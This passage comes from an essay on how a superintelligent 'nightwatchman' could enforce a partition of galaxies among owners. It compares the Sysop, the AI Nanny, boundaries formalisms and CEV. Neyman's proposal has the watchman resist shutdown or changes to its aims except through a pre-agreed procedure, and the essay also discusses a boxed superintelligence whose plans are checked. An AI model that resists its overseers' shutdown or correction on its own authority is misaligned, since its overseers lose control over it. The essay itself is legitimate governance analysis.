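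Forethought suggest that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once settlers have occupied every star they can reach and galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one region can't then spread to another. They think the vast majority of lives might come after this point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But owners in the Milky Way and Andromeda will stay within reach of one another, so a shutdown would leave them exposed. Forethought also acknowledge that a shutdown would leave nothing to prevent mass suffering.

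### Seeing a violation and stopping it

The nightwatchman has several powers that a partition wouldn't need, such as enforcing contracts and raising taxes. To protect each share, an enforcer must at least detect violations and stop them before they finish. It must also survive attempts to remove it, since an attacker might disable it first, and reproduce wherever people settle, since an attack might happen somewhere it had never reached.

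A weaker enforcer might detect most of what matters, but not all of it. Under Plan A, the United States and China trace existing AI chips through sales records and search for large data centres, which are hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they would find 98.5 percent of the chips. A country that had hidden the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. That may be enough for a treaty lasting ten or fifteen years, but it wouldn't protect a partition for a million years, particularly because better chips and algorithms would let a cheat do the same damage with less hardware.

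How closely the enforcer has to watch depends on the smallest project that could do serious harm. An invasion fleet would be hard to miss, and although a laboratory designing a virus is easier to hide, Neyman expects a night watchman to detect that too. Forethought would tolerate surveillance that lets a few people avoid their taxes, but not surveillance that lets anyone trigger vacuum decay.

Forethought say enforcement has to be 100 percent reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. If settlers occupied a million star systems in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, with one nightwatchman per system, there would be 2 × 10¹⁶ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures below one in a hundred, each could have at most a one in two quintillion chance of ever failing. Forethought hope that backups, error correction and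 software mathematically proven correct might make this possible. That standard is reasonable for preventing disasters that could destroy everything, but an enforcer that only guarded property could be much less reliable, since one failure might lose one owner one star.

After detecting a violation, the enforcer has to stop it in time. Suppose it inspects a factory every i days and needs r days to shut it down, while the owner needs b days to turn the factory's machines into a usable weapon. An owner who starts right after an inspection has i + r days before the shutdown, so the enforcer needs

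i + r < b

If the conversion takes 30 days and a shutdown takes 5, inspections must be less than 25 days apart. Distance makes this much harder. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is over four light-years away, so an order from Earth would arrive more than eight years after the violation it responded to. Forethought mentions Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to travel from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

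An enforcer that couldn't intervene directly might still be able to threaten. Before the handover, Plan A relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, each country moves to seize its rival's machines, and the rival destroys them rather than let them be captured. This could deter a government that values its data centres, but it wouldn't deter one that expected to win before its rival reacted, or a group that wanted to destroy everything.

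Neyman also considers an even weaker enforcer, with no forces of its own, that would try to prevent wars through diplomacy. It might calm two governments that had misunderstood each other. But it would do little to solve a commitment problem, because it couldn't guarantee the terms of a deal.

### Surviving and spreading

If any party could switch the enforcer off, an invader would do that first. Neyman's night watchman therefore resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure that its creators agreed on in advance. He suggests that the procedure require a consensus of the world's major powers, without naming the United States or China, because those two may not matter in a hundred years.

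A party too weak to defeat a nightwatchman might forge a message announcing that everyone had voted to repeal the ban on invasion. The nightwatchman would need to recognise a real vote, which might have been held in another galaxy millions of years earlier.

To survive, an enforcer must also keep up with everyone else. In a 2001 mailing-list discussion, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, one participant argued that a Sysop had to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. That level could be very different in a thousand years. Goertzel's Nanny has to hold others back because it can't quickly improve itself. Neyman would let the night watchman improve, so that other people's AIs could safely improve too.

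Neyman also describes ways to divide this power. A Chinese night watchman might oversee America and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Alternatively, one system might choose an action, a second check that the rules allowed it, and a third carry it out. Divided power is harder to abuse but may fail to stop an attack. If China invaded Taiwan, for example, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion while the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one.

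The nightwatchman differs most clearly from designs for Earth in its power to reproduce. Under a weaker plan, settlers would leave first and guards would follow. Suppose a probe sets out at 99 percent of the speed of light for a star ten light-years away, and a guard follows ten years later at 99.9 percent. The guard arrives 9.9 years after the settlers, who may have built defences. If the settlers don't stop at the star, the guard needs about 1,100 years to catch them. The first dangerous probe therefore has to carry a guard. Forethought admit that nobody knows how capable a probe must be to count as dangerous.

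The table compares what each design is supposed to do. It omits the singleton because that category covers several of the other designs.

| Design | Sees | Stops in time | Survives | Spreads with settlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal state | Its own territory | Some crimes, and punishes others | Attacks by its own citizens | No |
| Sysop | All matter in human space | Any forbidden act | Any attack | Yes |
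| AI Nanny | Earth | Dangerous technology | For up to 200 years | No |
| Gatekeeper | Work on superintelligence | A second superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |
| Plan A's handover | What inspectors can find | Use of the weapons it controls | Not specified | Only with a separate guard on each probe |
| Nightwatchman | Industry and computing in each colony | Invasions and galactic disasters | Any attack, until it switches itself off | Yes |

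### A neighbour builds launchers

Suppose the owner of a star starts building launchers, long magnetic tracks that throw cargo towards other stars. The owner plans to sell goods to the neighbours, but they fear an invasion.

The nightwatchman can easily see the tracks and measure their power supply, but it can't tell from the power supply what they are for. The energy that accelerates a one-kilogram missile to 90 percent of the speed of light could also accelerate about 26 tonnes of cargo to 1 percent. So the nightwatchman has to know how fast each track can launch things, where it points and what the cargo contains. It has to check for brakes, because a shipment without them is useless to a customer but could serve as a bomb. An invasion force would need brakes too, so the nightwatchman also has to check for machines that could build an army on arrival.

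Suppose the nightwatchman then tries to infer each owner's intentions from the launcher's capacity. Say that 100 of 100,000 launcher projects are for conquest, and 90 of those 100 have far more capacity than their trade contracts require. So do 5 percent of the honest projects, because their owners are optimistic about sales. The nightwatchman would find 90 conquerors and 4,995 honest traders with suspiciously large launchers. If it destroyed all of these launchers, it would ruin about 55 honest businesses for each conqueror it stopped, and would still miss ten conquerors.

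The nightwatchman could avoid most of this guesswork by controlling what leaves the owner's territory. The owner may build as many launchers as he likes, but only the nightwatchman can unlock them. It checks the speed, aim and contents of every shipment, and puts a copy of itself aboard anything that could found a colony. A forbidden launch fails, like an illegal operation under the Sysop. The owner's motives then matter much less, because even a would-be conqueror can send out only permitted cargo.

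An enforcer would have to check where shipments are aimed. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram of cargo carries as much energy as about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, so a speed limit low enough to make shipments harmless would end most trade between stars.

If the owner refuses the lock or starts to remove it, the nightwatchman has to act before the owner can fire. Neyman imagines a case on Earth in which Russia prepares to invade Poland. The nightwatchman would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the nightwatchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The nightwatchman could give the owner of the launchers a similar warning, but it may have little time to do so. If the owner could break the lock and fire within an hour, the nightwatchman would need machinery already in place that could disable the track in less than an hour.

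The neighbours also need to be able to check that the lock works. Otherwise, they may attack before the owner finishes the launchers, or build weapons against them. A nightwatchman might be almost invisible in daily life, as Bostrom suggests, but it would have to show the neighbours enough of its work to convince them that they didn't need to arm.

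## What an enforcer would have to value

A nightwatchman strong enough to lock every launcher in a galaxy could also take the galaxy for itself. Owners who know how strong it is still don't know whether it will protect their shares, seize them or ignore them. *On owning galaxies* argues that human life depends on many specific conditions, and that a great many possible goals for a superintelligence would destroy those conditions. A partition depends on further conditions, such as who counts as an owner and where each share ends, so an AI is very unlikely to uphold a partition by accident.

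Benevolence wouldn't be enough to guarantee anyone's share either. Alexander notes in the discussion below the same essay that an AI with humanity's interests at heart might redistribute all wealth. It might take a hermit's spare galaxies and give them to a crowded neighbour. That might be the right thing to do, but the hermit's share would never have been guaranteed.

The owners could instead build an enforcer that obeys somebody, such as a council of shareholders. The council and its successors would then have to want the shares upheld, even after a million years of chances to vote themselves larger ones. In both cases, either the enforcer or whoever it obeys must have the thin target as a goal, and somebody has to write down what that target contains.

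### What "nobody crosses a border" leaves open

The simplest rule, that nothing may cross a border, would ban starlight if taken literally, because every star shines into its neighbours' shares. The parties would instead have to limit the total energy that all owners together send into a share. If the limit applied to each owner separately, even one of a thousandth of a watt per square metre, which is weaker than moonlight, would let a million owners aiming at the same habitat deliver 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun on Earth.

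An energy limit would not stop propaganda or computer viruses, because they need very little energy. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagines an American superintelligence ordered to disrupt Chinese culture, or a Chinese one ordered to disrupt America's. The reader thinks the night watchman could stop this but would find it hard to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate. Blocking every message that people would regret hearing would also block bad news, and blocking only lies would require the night watchman to decide which religions are true. It could let each owner refuse any message, but then a ruler who owned a share could keep everyone in it ignorant of the outside world.

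Threats are harder still, because an owner can threaten to do something they have every right to do. Neyman gives the example of the United States telling Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will draw pictures of Muhammad. Neyman would have the night watchman prevent this kind of extortion even if the drawings never left America. To do so, the watchman has to work out what the Americans would have done if no deal had been possible. An offer not to draw the pictures is an ordinary trade if American artists were going to draw them anyway, but extortion if they would have drawn them only to apply pressure. Anyone with a nosy preference can be extorted this way, since a neighbour can threaten to do whatever that person hates most.

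Preparing an attack doesn't cross a border either, and an enforcer that waits for the fleet to leave may be too late. It needs to know how sure it must be before it acts. Let W be the harm of disabling an innocent owner's factory and H the harm of a successful attack, and assume that intervening always stops the attack. If the probability that the owner is planning one is q, intervening does less expected harm than waiting when qH is greater than (1 − q)W, or

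q > W/(W + H)

If an attack would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken raid, the enforcer should act once the probability of an attack passes 1 percent. If a project might destroy a galaxy, and that would be a billion times as bad as a mistaken raid, the threshold drops to about one in a billion, and few physics laboratories would fall below it. The parties therefore have to agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, which an agreement on borders does not settle.

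### Copies, mergers and wills

The enforcer also has to know whose share it is protecting. One worry is that people could copy themselves to win later rounds of galaxies. The critic of *AI 2040* who had suggested those rounds replied that the rules could treat all clones of a person as one entity. People might also secretly raise large numbers of loyal children, but the critic thought that forcing children into loyalty would raise human rights concerns and might violate the universal rights in *AI 2040*'s epilogue.

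Without a rule for counting copies, the scheme fails quickly. Suppose 8 billion people are due equal shares in the next round and one of them makes 8 billion copies. If every copy counts as a person, the copies get half of everything. Counting them as one entity prevents this, but after a thousand years, two copies of the same woman might have different religions and different enemies, and it would be strange to still treat them as one owner.

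The parties could avoid questions of personal identity by keeping a register of everyone alive on a certain date. Each person on it would get a share, and anyone created later would get only what their makers gave them. An enforcer could apply this rule without making any judgement. But a child born the day after the cutoff would have no claim to any resources, and an owner could create a billion people with nothing to live on. Yudkowsky's proposal to make creators give each new person a minimum of resources would deal with that, but the enforcer would then have to judge what counts as a person.

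Merging raises the opposite problem. If two owners lose a share by merging into one mind, they have a reason to hide the merger. If they keep both shares, repeated mergers could produce an owner large enough to overwhelm its neighbours' defences.

Deciding what happens to a dead owner's share is no easier. If the neighbours get it, they gain from the death. If the owner's will determines who gets it, a dead person's instructions could govern a galaxy for a billion years. English common law long limited such instructions with the rule against perpetuities, under which a gift failed unless it was certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. That limit is hard to apply to digital owners, who might spend ten million years in storage and then wake up and ask for their share back.

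Nobody can settle all such cases in advance, so Neyman would add a way to resolve ambiguities. A panel of humans, perhaps with AI assistance, could interpret the rules as courts interpret statutes. Or the night watchman could simulate a panel and do what its members would agree on, or work out a fair bargain that weights the world powers by their strength. The last option would reward countries for gaining strength before a dispute. The simulated panel resembles coherent extrapolated volition on a small scale, since the enforcer would act on its prediction of what people would conclude after thinking a question through. A thin target may therefore need some of the same methods as a full merged target, but only for disputes over the rules.

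### Boundaries as a formal target

Some researchers hope to define borders generally enough that an enforcer could recognise a violation without a long list of cases. Critch, who worked out how a jointly built machine should weigh its makers' goals, has also written a series of posts on boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) describes a boundary as the part of a living system that approximately separates cause and effect inside the system from cause and effect outside it. The passive part of the boundary carries influence inwards, as eyes and ears do, and the active part carries influence outwards, as hands do. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

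The idea builds on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once their values are known. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak. Call the inside V, the active part of the boundary A, the passive part P and the environment E. The infiltration at time t is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

I stands for mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about one thing are removed by knowing another. The formula measures how much the outside world reveals about what happens next inside a person, beyond what the person's current state and senses already reveal.

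Suppose a gunman tosses a coin out of the victim's sight and shoots if it lands heads. The coin determines whether the victim is alive a moment later, so the infiltration is one bit. If he only shouts the result, the sound reaches the victim through the ear. Once the state of the ear is known, the coin gives no further information about what happens to the victim, so the infiltration is zero. This matches the ordinary view that shouting isn't assault. But propaganda and threats also arrive through the eyes and ears, so their infiltration would also be zero, however much damage they did.

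The score also depends on how unpredictable the attack is. A gunman who shoots with a probability of 99 percent produces only 0.08 bits of infiltration, and one who is certain to shoot produces none, because a certain outcome carries no information. One critic concluded that the definition should depend on interventions instead. Under that definition, something has a boundary if changing the outside world, for instance by firing a bullet, would leave the inside much the same.

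Markov blankets also have trouble with moving objects. If each variable describes a fixed region of space, the blanket is a fixed set of regions, so it can't follow a grasshopper that might hop left or right. Defenders of the approach think a more flexible definition could follow it, but admit they don't have a full answer.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* also covers leaks in the other direction, called exfiltration, and connects them with privacy. An enforcer that inspects an owner's computers causes exfiltration, so by this measure it violates the boundaries it is supposed to protect. The parties would have to decide how much inspection to accept for how much safety.

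The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats boundaries as a moral and political idea. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he argues that an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips is frightening in large part because it is willing to kill people and take what they have. Someone can have very odd values and still be a good neighbour. If that is right, the parties to a partition could keep their different values as long as they all respected boundaries. They would still have to decide where the boundaries ran in galaxies that nobody had reached.

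### Are prohibitions enough?

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed building an AI's safety rules out of such boundaries. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) puts forward his deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that there is some set of features of the future, which humans can understand, such that keeping all of them close to zero would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe, and that this is achievable with technology within the reach of science. A feature might measure how badly anyone violates people's boundaries. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* records that Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of progress by Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A note from 2024 calls the 2022 draft largely outdated and points readers to a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

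*Safety first* gives the reasoning behind the hypothesis. To be safe, people only need to rule out actively harmful outcomes, which may be easier than giving an AI all of their values. The "MVP" in the other post's title stands for minimum viable product, a software term for the simplest version worth releasing.

In a series of tweets that the post quotes, Dalrymple describes a "night watchman Singleton" that would give every citizen a baseline of security and do nothing else. If vᵢ is how badly someone has violated citizen i's boundaries and sᵢ is how far that citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources, it would try to maximise

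U = the lowest value, over all citizens, of −vᵢ and −sᵢ

The best possible score is zero. Because only the worst case counts, the night watchman would never sacrifice one person to make a billion others slightly safer. But suppose somebody has already suffered an irreversible violation of size 10. The score can't rise above −10, so the night watchman gains nothing by preventing violations of size 9 against everyone else. Economists fix this with a rule called leximin, which compares the second-worst cases when the worst are tied, then the third-worst, and so on.

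Even under leximin, the night watchman would violate every other citizen's boundaries by 5 if doing so reduced the worst violation from 10 to 9. Nozick discussed this kind of trade in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. An official whose goal is to minimise violations of rights will punish a man he knows to be innocent if that stops a mob from killing many people. Nozick thought that rights should instead be side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, including the goal of protecting rights. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* also opposes giving an AI the task of minimising violations.

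An enforcer under a strict rule against crossing borders couldn't disable an attacker's weapons, because it would have to enter the attacker's share to reach them. Dalrymple suggests that a night watchman should defend everyone's boundaries, "including those of aggressors", and Neyman's watchman would destroy an invader's weapons without hurting anyone. So the rule needs an exception that lets the enforcer cross a border to stop a worse crossing, with no more force than necessary. The enforcer then has to judge which crossing is worse and how much force it needs.

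Prohibitions also leave out much of what people want. According to an explanation of Dalrymple's plan quoted in the post, such an AI could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary. This omission is an advantage for a partition, because doctors and other AIs can treat cancer, and an enforcer that doesn't care about anyone's health has one less reason to interfere in their lives.

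A reply in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* argues that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure safety, and that following one could lead to a dystopia. For example, an enforcer whose goal was zero violations could permanently lock everyone in separate cells. This is a serious objection to giving an enforcer that goal, but a weaker one to an enforcer that only responds to violations, since it would have no reason to build the cells.

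By 2023 Dalrymple was considering a design in which the AI wouldn't need to value people. Its operators would keep the superintelligence in a box and accept only plans for limited tasks, after verifying that each plan violated nobody's boundaries. The thin target would then be in the criteria for checking plans rather than in the AI. The operators would still have to write those criteria, and the other parties would have to trust them to run only the plans that passed.

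### A sealed galaxy

An owner who tortured a trillion digital people in a sealed galaxy would not cross any border. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes close to accepting the equivalent on Earth. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where the authorities keep the peace between communities but don't reform them, even those that treat their members badly. He is wary of giving anyone the power to impose one idea of justice on everybody. His archipelago differs from a borders-only partition only in that members must be free to leave, although he doesn't think communities have to make leaving easy.

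One online commenter worried that plans like *AI 2040*'s might give a dictator arbitrary power over about 10⁵² future people, if China received a share of the universe and could do as it liked there. The commenter thought this would be wrong even if those people had lives worth living, but allowed that a dictator might not use the resources for anything terrible.

An enforcer could make a dictator's subjects worse off. Today's dictators grow old, lose wars and face revolts. Advanced medicine might prevent aging, AI police might prevent revolts, and an enforcer of borders would keep him from losing wars. But a dictator who is refused a share might race to take everything. If he had a 30 percent chance of winning but would settle for 20 percent of the universe, the deal would leave fewer people under his rule on average, though it would also guarantee that some people lived under it.

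What the enforcer has to do depends on who owns the dictator's share. If he owns it, rebels who seize a planet are thieves, and the enforcer has to give it back to him. If the residents own it, the enforcer has to judge when they have rejected their ruler. Neyman would have the night watchman stop authoritarian governments from using AI to make themselves permanent. The night watchman would also stop a genocide, but leave one-off murders to national governments. Both duties go well beyond border control, and the second requires it to decide when murders amount to genocide.

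### The right to leave

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a framework in which people may found any kind of community but may not force anyone to stay. A community that treats its members badly will lose them to better ones. Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), where people who dislike their neighbours' laws can settle new islands and write their own. A central government prevents wars and pollution between the islands, protects communities from media they don't want, and guarantees everyone's right to leave.

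Both writers worry about children, who can't use a right to leave that they have never heard of. Nozick says they must somehow be told about the alternatives, but recognises that their parents' community may object. Alexander's central government makes sure they learn about other communities. An enforcer of the right to leave would therefore have to override an owner's refusal of messages, at least in this case, and decide what the children needed to hear.

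Leaving also requires transport. A digital person could travel as data at the speed of light, but the owner's computer has to send the data and then delete the original. If the original keeps running, a copy has escaped but the prisoner is still there. The traveller also needs a destination. Since no other owner has to let anyone in, the parties would have to set aside territory for refugees.

The right to leave restrains a tyrant more when people can take resources with them. If each of a ruler's billion subjects could leave with a billionth of his share, he would lose half his stars by driving half of them away. He would lose none if they had to leave with nothing, and might even prefer that they go.

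None of this helps people whose ruler designed them. An owner who can create minds can design them never to ask to leave, and an enforcer that only counted requests to leave would conclude that everyone in that owner's share was content.

### Banning torture everywhere

The universal rights in *AI 2040*'s epilogue protect people wherever they live. In the space supplement, the AI Futures Project considers how to define torture and slavery, and acknowledges that superintelligences might need to reflect for some time to find the exact limits. Open questions include what counts as a negative experience and whether to excuse one that is necessary for a very good life, as a painful operation or marathon training might be. The enforcer would also have to decide whether a detailed simulation of a person, run only to predict what that person will do, can itself be a victim.

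Forethought's universal code is narrower. It protects property, forbids destroying the universe, and forbids suffering only on an astronomical scale. Forethought worries that too broad a code could close off moral progress, while too minimal a one would let rogue actors get around its wording. For example, if the great powers had fixed a permanent code of property rights in 1700, it would have protected slave owners. And if a code banned pain above a certain intensity, an owner could run a billion minds just below the limit.

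A reader of the supplement asked why AIs that could answer such questions would stop there. With slightly more time, they could presumably solve most other philosophical problems too, and the delegates could find out what an ideal civilisation looked like before negotiating a treaty. The reader also complained that the plan treats skill in philosophy as something that comes automatically with superintelligence. One of the plan's writers largely agreed, saying that the AIs might well solve nearly all these problems and that the scenario spelled out particular terms mainly to be concrete. The writer accepted that AIs might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Plan A would give people many years with roughly human-level AIs to make progress on it.

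The reader's argument works if a ban on torture requires a correct theory of suffering, but a ban that protects humans probably doesn't. Courts convict torturers without a theory of consciousness because the victims are much like the judges. Digital minds do require such a theory, since an owner could build one that was in agony but told every inspector it was happy. Even a complete theory of ethics would not settle what the enforcer should do, because a ruler can know that torture is wrong and still refuse to sign a treaty that forbids it.

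Some people would instead limit what owners may do with their property. One commenter noted that a person can buy a dog but may not torture it, and suggested that galaxies could come with the same condition. The owner would install an inspection system that proved there was no torture in the galaxy and revealed nothing else. Neighbours who cared about suffering would then demand much less in return for letting the owner have the galaxy. Another commenter replied that an owner who controlled the system could hide things from it, and that an outsider who controlled it could use it against the owner.

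The first commenter's later example was a promise that a galaxy will not contain the optimal packing of 17 squares. The tightest known way to fit 17 equal squares inside a larger one is ugly, and a neighbour might prefer that nobody use it. This is a nosy preference, as is the wish that nobody be tortured in a distant galaxy, so the parties must decide which nosy preferences deserve enforcement. They could enforce only those that protect an unwilling victim, which would rule out torture but allow the squares. The enforcer would then need to know which things in a galaxy can be victims.

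### From borders to a complete ethics

The table starts with the least demanding rule, and each row adds to the ones above it. For the first three rules, the parties could replace much of the enforcer's judgement with numbers fixed in advance, such as a limit on energy or risk. Numbers help much less with the later rules, which depend on motives, consent and experience.

| Rule | What it prevents | What the enforcer has to judge |
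|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends fleets or harmful amounts of energy across a border | Conquest and theft | Where borders run, what is harmful, and who owns a share after copying, merging or death |
| Nobody prepares an attack | Surprise attacks | How likely an attack must be before it intervenes |
| Nobody risks destroying other shares | Disasters such as vacuum decay | Which experiments are dangerous, and how small a risk is acceptable |
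| Nobody extorts or manipulates other owners | Threats and hostile propaganda | What people intend, and where persuasion ends |
| Anyone may leave | Captivity, for people who know they can go and want to | Who counts as a person, whether they chose freely, and what they may take |
| Nobody causes suffering on an astronomical scale | The largest atrocities | Which minds can suffer, and how much suffering is too much |
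| Nobody tortures or enslaves anyone | Abuse of individuals in any share | The same questions for every single mind, and which hardships to excuse |
| All resources go to their best use | Any waste or wrong, at the price of abolishing shares | What is good, which makes this a full merged target |

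## Whether a minimal shared target is easier to agree on than a full one

An enforcer's list of rules can grow into a complete ethics, so the parties have to decide where to stop. People who want a minimal target would keep the list short, because rivals who disagree about nearly everything might still agree to ban invasions. People who want a full merged target reply that a short list avoids fewer disagreements than it seems to, and may leave everyone with less of what they want.

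### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, recalled that someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up the same list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

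A partition could win support in the same way. A monastery might accept a ban on invasion because its monks believe God forbids killing, a hedonist because war causes pain, and a one-party state because it wants to stay in power.

The philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. He contrasted it with a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only because neither was strong enough to impose its faith. In an overlapping consensus, each side has its own moral reasons to keep the terms, so it keeps them even as its power grows. Parties who could prove to each other that they had such reasons would have no commitment problem. But a ruler who signs because he fears losing a war has only agreed to a truce. Rawls also expected an overlapping consensus to develop gradually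 among people who had lived under the same democratic institutions, and the United States and China have no such shared history.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on who should win a case without sharing any general principle. This works for courts because they can wait for hard cases to arrive. Suppose two parties ban engineered viruses, one because viruses kill and the other because it thinks nobody should redesign life. They will agree that the ban should cover a bioweapon but disagree about whether it should cover a virus that cures a disease. An enforcer that has to act within hours can't wait for them to settle that disagreement.

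The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was also easier to adopt because it wasn't binding. Governments split the binding version into two treaties, which they didn't agree on until 1966 and which took effect only in 1976. A minimal shared target would have to be binding from the start.

The main advantage of a minimal shared target is that it leaves many questions open. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who have become classical utilitarians and care only about total happiness. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. More reflection might drive them further apart, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart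 after 100 miles.

Suppose negotiators have an independent 95 percent chance of settling each question. They would have a 60 percent chance of settling every question on a list of ten, but only a 0.6 percent chance on a list of 100. Real questions aren't independent, and a longer list can help, because each side can give way on the points it cares about least.

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman compares talks between the great powers to the drafting of the US Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about whether large states should have more votes, but they wanted a union enough to compromise. Neyman thinks the great powers would want peace enough to do the same, although China might insist on an exception for Taiwan. The comparison is less comforting than Neyman suggests, because the compromise protected the slave trade until 1808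 and enslaved people had no vote on it. Similarly, a minimal target might be easy to agree on because digital minds and later generations will not be at the talks.

### From shares to weights

A ban on invasion doesn't determine who gets which galaxies. One of Neyman's readers pointed out that war is the last resort behind today's negotiations, so an enforcer that bans war has to replace it with another fallback. On Earth, the parties could fall back on existing property, but nobody owns the stars, so space has no obvious equivalent. If galaxies go to whoever arrives first when talks fail, the country with the best rockets can hold out for most of them. If they stay empty until everyone agrees, the most patient country has the advantage. The parties would have to agree on a fallback before the enforcer started work, and any of them might refuse if the new one left it worse off than the old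 one.

A full merged target replaces the dispute over the size of each share with a similar one over how much weight each person's values get. A reader of Arbital's article on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) listed some rival claims. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, another wants to include animals, and a third, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Others want to count the dead, or people who would have been born later.

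Arbital defends counting everyone alive as the simplest rule for whom to include. If people would, on reflection, want to include animals or the dead, their extrapolated wishes can add them later, whereas a mistake in the starting list might be permanent. The reader replied that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and that this was a strange way to prevent a conflict among them.

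If the head of a company has a 5 percent chance of winning the race outright and values every galaxy equally, racing is worth a billion galaxies on average. An equal share is worth two and a half galaxies. An equal weight in the merged goal would usually be worth no more, so offering it instead of a share wouldn't make agreement more attractive.

Weights can even be harder to agree on than shares. In the earlier example of a merged AI that had to choose between gardens and computers, a weight of 51 percent was enough to turn every galaxy into gardens. Raising a party's share from 49 to 51 percent gains it 400 million galaxies, while raising its weight by the same amount could gain it all 20 billion.

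Supporters of CEV have a good answer to part of this. The parties need to agree only on the procedure, and CEV might itself result in a partition, so someone who prefers shares wouldn't necessarily lose anything by accepting CEV.

That supporter would be relying on what billions of other people turned out to want. Arbital considers that 90 percent of people might want, even on reflection, a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests allowing a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a veto, the AI would repeat the calculation without any part of anyone's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's welfare if it held unchecked power. A second veto would shut the AI down. But this gives contributors extra power in proportion to what they contributed, so people would have a new reason to compete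 to become contributors.

Agreement is also easier to reach before anyone knows the result. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks program an AI with CEV, look at its plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They may go back to fighting over the AI if they can cancel the plan, but if they can't look at it, they may miss an error that kills everyone. A minimal target carries less of this risk because the parties can see most of its terms when they sign.

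### A hundred galaxies

People who favour a full merged target also argue that separate shares waste opportunities. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 galaxies. A wants to live near home, so it values only the nearest ten. B values all 100 equally. If they split both the near and the far galaxies evenly, each gets five near ones and 45 far ones. A then has five of the ten galaxies it values and no use for its other 45, while B has 50 of the 100 it values.

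Both would do better if A gave B its 45 far galaxies for B's five near ones. A would then have all ten that it wants, and B would have 90.

A merged goal would produce the same result. Score each party's outcome as a fraction of the best it could get. A near galaxy then adds a tenth to A's score, or a hundredth to B's. If A's values have weight a and B's have weight 1 − a, a near galaxy should go to A when

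a/10 > (1 − a)/100

This holds for any a above one-eleventh, or about 9 percent. The far galaxies should go to B unless B has no weight. So the parties could disagree about whether A deserves 10 percent or 90 percent and still get the same galaxies.

Partition can do as well as the merged goal here if the enforcer allows trade and upholds contracts, as Forethought's nightwatchman would for settlers who ask it to. If the enforcer only guarded borders, both sides might end up worse off, because neither would want to hand over its galaxies first. A ban on selling shares might stop a few owners from buying up everything, but it would also block this exchange unless it exempted swaps.

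Forethought thinks the gains from trades like this could be enormous. If most people wanted an ordinary pleasant life in the Milky Way and a small group wanted as much happiness as possible anywhere, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the small group. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. Parties might also trade because they differ in patience, attitude to risk, or the kinds of planet they like.

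The parties can sometimes use the same galaxies too. Forethought gives the example of a hedonist and someone who values wisdom, who might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose this society gives each of them 90 percent of the value they could get by using the same resources for their own goal alone, and each cares about happiness or wisdom wherever it occurs. If they divide 100 galaxies, each gets 50 galaxies' worth of value. If they sign a contract to build the mixed society everywhere, each gets 90. The enforcer would then have to check what both owners were doing inside their shares.

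Some parties would gain nothing from trade. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. The only thing either wants from the other is more room. A merged goal could not serve both of them better than a partition would, and with unequal weights it might give one of them nothing.

### When A objects to what B does

In the trade so far, A doesn't care what happens in B's galaxies. Now suppose that B's people like to gamble, and A thinks gambling is wicked wherever it happens. B values a galaxy at 1 if its people can gamble there and 0.9 if they can't. For A, each galaxy with gambling is as bad as losing a fifth of a near galaxy.

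If the enforcer upholds only borders, B's people gamble in all 90 of their galaxies. A has its ten near galaxies but loses 18 galaxies' worth of value, so its total is −8 and it would rather nobody had settled any galaxies.

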